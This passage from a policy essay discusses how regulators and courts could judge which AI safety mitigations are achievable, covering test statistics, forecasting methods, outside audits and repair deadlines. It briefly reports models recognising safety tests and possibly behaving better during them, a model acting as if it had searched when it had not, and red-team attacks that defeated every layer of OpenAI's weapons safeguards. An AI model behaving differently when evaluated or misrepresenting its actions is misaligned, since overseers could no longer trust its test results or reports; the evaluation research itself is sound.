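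The most dependable remedy is a duty that applies regardless of what the company admits. California's Pure Air Act of 1968 moved in this direction by setting exhaust limits for each model year up to 1974 without waiting for anyone to certify a device, and Congress went further with the federal car limits of 1970. Legislators who set limits this way have to predict what will be possible, and they may be wrong. For AI, they could avoid part of that difficulty by requiring every large developer to run the regulator's tests on a fixed schedule and report all the results, with a heavy penalty for withholding any. The regulator would then already know most of what a published success would reveal, so a developer would gain almost nothing by staying silent. A developer could still choose not to develop a better safeguard, but its test scores would soon fall behind those of any competitor that did.

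## How to judge what mitigation is achievable

Even if every large developer ran the same tests on a fixed schedule, a regulator would still have to decide what the results prove. A court must make the same decision when a plaintiff points to a rollback or a rival's filter. Seven questions can help them decide whether such a demonstration supports a legal duty.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that falls short |
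|---|---|---|
| Is it the same behaviour? | Results on the conduct the duty covers | Success against flattery, offered as proof about self-harm |
| How large was the effect? | Failure rates before and after, on the same test | An announcement that the fault is gone |
| Does it hold in realistic and hostile use? | Samples of real conversations, and attackers who adapt | Single prompts from cooperative testers |
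| Does it last? | Repeat tests after each update | One result at launch |
| Are the side effects acceptable? | Wrongful refusals and changes in other safety scores | A higher refusal rate alone |
| What did it cost? | Staff time, computing, delay and lost usefulness | The hours between the outcry and the fix |
| Can other developers repeat it? | Results on another company's model, or a method others can buy or copy | One company's success with a secret method |

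A court can't use results on a different behaviour, or results without a measured effect, to decide what level of protection to require. The other answers affect whom the duty should cover and how demanding it should be. A secret method can support imposing a duty on the company that has it, even if competitors can't yet copy it. How much an unknown cost matters depends on whether the law weighs costs against benefits.

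Repeat tests are necessary because a model's behaviour changes even between releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT for OpenAI. The rate of each kind often varied more while a single model was in use than it changed when OpenAI released the next model. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of the variation within a single model's use.

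The regulator also has to define failure before anyone measures it. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions, using 9,000 answers from each model. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. The broadest definition would penalise GPT-OSS for many outputs that probably harmed nobody.

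### How many tests are enough

Suppose a developer runs n independent test conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above about 30. The developer can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that no patient had during a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

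To show a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, a developer needs 300,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the developer needs about 474,000 tests in total, and if two fail, about 630,000.

| Highest failure rate the tests leave open | Failure-free tests needed | Failures that rate allows in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
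| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000 |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 allows 10,000 failures in a billion conversations. The total depends on which conversations the law counts. If the law counted only those involving suicidal intent, and they made up 0.15% of the billion, the same rate would allow only 15 failures in 1.5 million conversations.

Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more tests than showing that it is below a limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes ten million runs. They tested models on school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that a few inputs caused most of the errors. For example, about 82% of one model's failures on one problem occurred when a particular fraction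 was 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and correcting for this in the estimate, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. Conversations about suicide don't vary as neatly as arithmetic problems, so a regulator should not expect savings of that size.

Because failures cluster in this way, tests chosen by the developer are weaker evidence. A developer that left the fraction 2/7 out of its test, even by accident, would have missed about four-fifths of the failures. The 3/n rule covers only the kind of conversation that the developer sampled. It also requires the tests to be independent, and rewording each of 300 conversations a thousand times is much closer to running 300 independent tests than 300,000.

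The software that grades the answers may also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever a study reports no harm. If the software catches only a share s of the failures, the limit rises to about 3/(n × s). If it misses half of them, the developer needs twice as many clean tests to reach the same limit.

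An overall failure rate can also hide poor protection for some people. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats this danger as basic to measuring these systems. Suppose a developer runs 300,000 tests without a failure, split equally among eight languages. Each language gets 37,500 tests, which show only that the failure rate for its speakers is below 8 in 100,000.

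A count of known failures leaves out the types nobody has thought of. A common way to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new type is to divide the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 3,000 tests turned up twelve such types, the estimate is 12/3,000, or 0.4%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits on this chance that stay valid however long testing continues, and checks them in 1,000 simulated evaluations of coding sessions. A regulator could ask for such a limit alongside the ordinary failure rate.

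### Evidence from developers

Developers have the best data because only they can see how people use their products. Williams and colleagues used such data to forecast how new models would behave. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model then counted the bad answers. After the release, they compared the forecast with how the new model behaved. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

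When a type of harmful content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. A higher score in one of OpenAI's system cards therefore doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures in real use.

The usual tests are also easy for a model to recognise, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classed at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations as tests.

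The new method also has faults. GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had searched for something, in 35.2 of every 100,000 cases, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. On average across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. OpenAI also chose the categories and graders for its own product.

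### Evidence from outsiders

Outside evaluators have less reason to overlook a failure. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which was supposed to notify parents of dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes a test with more than 4,000 prompts, run partly before the launch and partly after. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed and some had become worse. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert followed. Fowler (2026), who took part, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of these conversations lasted an hour.

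These findings are good evidence that the alerts were unreliable, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary teenagers, because the testers chose the conversations. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns for stricter rules, so a regulator would want to repeat the test. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT at about the same time (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). Usage figures could help outsiders estimate how often the alerts fail.

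Outsiders can already make rough estimates. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data.

However, public data may reveal almost nothing about how a quick fix worked. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

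A legal duty also needs someone who can check compliance. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues distinguished technical feasibility from institutional feasibility, the government's capacity to carry out a rule. They argued that no American agency was well placed to audit AI systems, and that the independence of private auditors is notoriously hard to secure. It would be sensible for the developer to supply real conversations with personal details removed, and for an evaluator paid by the regulator to draw the sample, choose the graders and keep some of the tests secret.

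### Comparison with the best performer

Comparing companies shows what at least one of them has achieved, which is the idea behind the best-performer floor in air pollution law. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, their published policies on catastrophic risks, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The paper also calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, three times the median.

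The gap is strong evidence against a claim that better commitments are impossible, since at least one company has already made each of them. But no single company has made them all, whereas a plant that helps to set an air pollution floor has achieved its whole result. The study also scored companies' promises rather than their conduct. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. The scoring involved judgment, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

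The scores for each category are more useful to a legislator than the total. For risk governance, such as internal audits and clear responsibility for decisions, the combined best score was 75% and the median 20%. For analysing and evaluating risk, the figures were 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist, while good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If they are right, a law could require the best governance practices soon, but better risk analysis would need a technology-forcing rule that gives companies more time.

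### Expert judgment

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts about 27 measures, including outside audits, incident reports, filters and the removal of dangerous knowledge from models. Of the 303 people they approached, 76 gave complete answers. The respondents rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk, and could mark it "Not feasible" if the science wasn't mature enough.

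At most 9% of respondents called any one measure infeasible, so the researchers report that at least 91% considered each measure feasible. The measures most often called infeasible were identity checks on customers (9%), removing knowledge from a trained model (8%) and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough (7%). Respondents were more divided on whether the measures would work. Only 2% called filters infeasible, but the share who agreed that filters would be effective ranged from 51% to 84%, depending on the risk.

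The 91% figure is weaker evidence of feasibility than it seems. The researchers apparently counted experts as finding a measure feasible unless they chose "Not feasible", even if they answered "I don't know". Only 24 people commented on feasibility, and some were sceptical. People from industry, who know most about putting such measures into practice, made up 17.2% of those invited but 7.9% of those who answered. The researchers also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them, and didn't ask them to weigh costs.

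A court could use the survey to reject a claim that experts regard filters as impossible, but not to decide how often a filter may fail. Expert judgment is more valuable on questions that measurement can't settle, such as whether a chatbot answered a suicidal teenager well or whether a leaked instruction would help someone build a weapon.

### What steerability could change in the law

Proof that developers can steer their models could affect four settings in a safety law:

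- how strict the duty is
- how soon it applies
- who bears the burden of proof
- how fast a developer must fix a known fault

How strict the legal duty is should depend on measured failure rates. A developer may change a prompt in an hour and still leave half the failures in place, so the time a change takes doesn't indicate how strict the duty should be.

As in the lead standard, how soon a duty applies should depend on how much work remains. Developers should have days or weeks to switch on a filter they already have, and many months to build a safeguard that requires clinicians and retraining.

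The burden of proof should depend mainly on who holds the information. In Bonifacic (2026), *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, the experts argue that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products are accepted. A more moderate rule, modeled on the OSHA lead case, would require the regulator to show first that one developer had met the standard under realistic conditions. Other developers would then have to meet it or prove that their models differ in some relevant way. Casper and colleagues warn that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to obtain, and they propose starting with rules about process, such as documentation and testing. A legislature could therefore require testing based on fairly limited evidence, then wait for the results before setting a maximum failure rate.

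Speed bears most directly on the time allowed for repairs, because a quick fix is itself a measurement of how long a repair took. It also bears on the starting date for safeguards that need no new development. Repair time can matter as much as strictness, as a simple formula shows:

expected failures = relevant conversations per day × failure rate × days until the repair

Suppose a model handles ten million conversations a day, and an update introduces a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 of them. That causes 1,000 failures a day, or 30,000 if the developer takes 30 days to fix it. Halving the failure rate would reduce the total to 15,000, while fixing the fault in two days would reduce it to 2,000.

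A repair deadline should run from when staff learn of the fault or when an outsider sends a report that the developer can reproduce, whichever comes first. If it ran only from when the developer admitted the fault, the developer could gain time by not looking. The law should also separate containment from lasting repair, because a developer can often contain a fault within a day by restoring an older version or restricting a feature, while retraining the model takes longer. The developer would have to test the containment measure at least briefly, since xAI's first repair after the Hitler posts swung Grok's political answers too far the other way.

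### Three duties

The settings below are judgments about what current evidence could support.

| Setting | No self-harm instructions to minors in long conversations | No sexualised edits of real people's photographs | No serious help with weapons under determined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | A maximum failure rate, taken from the best measured result and lowered over time | A very low failure rate on secret test requests | A minimum amount of expert effort to break the safeguards |
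| Start | Tests at once, the maximum rate after about a year | At once where a filter exists, within months elsewhere | Before the release of any model capable of such help |
| Burden of proof | On the developer, once a competitor has met the rate | On the developer | On the developer |
| Repair of a known fault | Containment in a day or two, retraining in months | About a day | Hours or days to block a known attack |

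**Self-harm instructions.** OpenAI tests for this behaviour, including in long conversations, but it deliberately uses difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often real teenagers receive instructions. The Youth AI Safety Institute's result is about alerts to parents, and OpenAI may require more certainty before alerting a parent than before withholding an answer. The failed alerts still cast doubt on any safeguard that has to recognise danger over an hour of conversation.

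A regulator could fill the gap by applying the OpenAI forecasting method to long conversations in which the user seems to be a minor. Developers can't always tell who is a minor, so it would be simpler to withhold instructions from everyone, and adults would lose little. The duty should cover only instructions, so that the chatbot can still talk to a distressed teenager. The current evidence supports a duty to reduce failures and to correct reproducible ones quickly, but not a guarantee that failures will never occur.

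**Sexualised edits.** This duty has the best support of the three, because the requests are easy to recognise and other developers could buy or build a filter like Grok's at a modest cost. The evidence still lacks a failure rate. An evaluator could measure one by sending thousands of requests, some in other languages or disguised wording, with photographs of adults who had agreed to take part. It should also send innocent requests, such as fitting a swimsuit for a shop or editing a medical image, to count wrongful refusals. If 30,000 varied attempts produced no sexualised image, the evaluator could conclude that the failure rate for such attempts was below 1 in 10,000.

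The speed of past changes counts heavily in judging what mitigation is achievable. Since a developer can switch off a faulty editing feature in about a day, it would have little excuse for leaving it on for a month after a reproducible report.

**Weapons.** OpenAI's attack tests of GPT-5 are much better evidence for this duty than the repairs to Grok. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the attacks that got past the model and judged that none would have produced dangerous help with its separate monitor in place. If those 60 were a fair sample, then by the 3/n rule up to 5% of all the attacks that got past the model could still have produced dangerous help. Since 0.98% of attempts got past the model, that is at most about 1 dangerous answer in 2,000 attempts.

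But an average over attempts is a poor measure when attackers learn. Britain's AI Security Institute found a method that defeated every layer of OpenAI's defences, and anyone who had it could have reused it until OpenAI blocked it. A better standard would state how many hours skilled attackers with a given level of access must need to find such a method, and how quickly the developer must then block it. The developer should bear the burden of proof because it knows its defences best and a single successful attack could kill many people. Biologists doing legitimate work would still need a way to get access.

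### Small developers

A small company may be able to copy a safeguard but not prove that it works. If running and grading one test conversation cost 10 cents, 300,000 tests would cost $30,000. If a clinician spent five minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take 25,000 hours. Regulators could reduce this burden by providing shared tests and automatic graders that clinicians had checked on a sample.

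The small company also has less traffic to learn from. If it handles 100,000 relevant conversations a year, even a year without failures would show only that its failure rate was below 3 in 100,000.

A small developer with a higher failure rate can cause fewer failures in total and still put each user at greater risk. A company with 100,000 conversations and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can expect ten failures, while one with a billion conversations and a rate of 1 in 100,000 can expect 10,000. But a user of the smaller service is ten times as likely to encounter a failure in any given conversation. Allowing small developers a higher rate may be acceptable when the harm is mild. When a child might receive suicide instructions, it would be fairer to keep the same limit and give small developers more time and help to show that they comply. The weapons duty should be the same for developers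 of every size, because one answer could be enough to cause the harm.

Many small companies modify another developer's model instead of training their own, and they can weaken its safeguards without meaning to. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) compare regulating the companies that modify models, requiring the original developer to limit harmful modifications, and relying on guidance and ordinary injury law. The original developer can't foresee every modification, and a company modifying the model may know too little about it to judge the danger. Williams and colleagues expect that rules for original developers will be necessary, and would add narrow duties for the companies that modify models if those companies can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This division is workable when the model runs on the original developer's servers,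 because the developer can watch for dangerous modifications and refuse them.

### Openly released models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't patch the copies that others have downloaded. It can release a corrected version, but people can keep using and sharing the old one. A duty to repair a known fault within days therefore has little meaning for such a model, and how quickly a company updates its own chatbot is no evidence of what can be done about faults in published weights.

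The evidence has to come before release, and the tests have to include attackers who retrain the model to remove its refusals. A measure in the survey by Uuk and colleagues would help. The developer first offers the model through its own servers, to a few users and then to more, and publishes the weights only after monitoring has gone well. This gives the developer time to correct faults while it still can, although people may find new ones after the release.

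The three duties would apply differently to open models. A company that runs an open model as a chatbot for teenagers controls the system prompt, the filters and the conversation records, so it can carry the self-harm duty itself. The same is true of a website that offers image editing. Someone who runs the model on a home computer can remove every filter. The law can then do little except punish misuse and require the original developer to make the model less suited to it, for example by cleaning the training data.

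Weapons are the hardest case, because no known safeguard reliably survives retraining by a determined attacker. If a model could give serious help with a weapon, keeping its weights private is the only measure that now passes the test. Requiring this amounts to a ban on open release, which would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on open models. A legislature may reasonably ban the open release of models above a certain level of danger, but it should do so explicitly rather than leave a court to infer the ban from the word "feasible".
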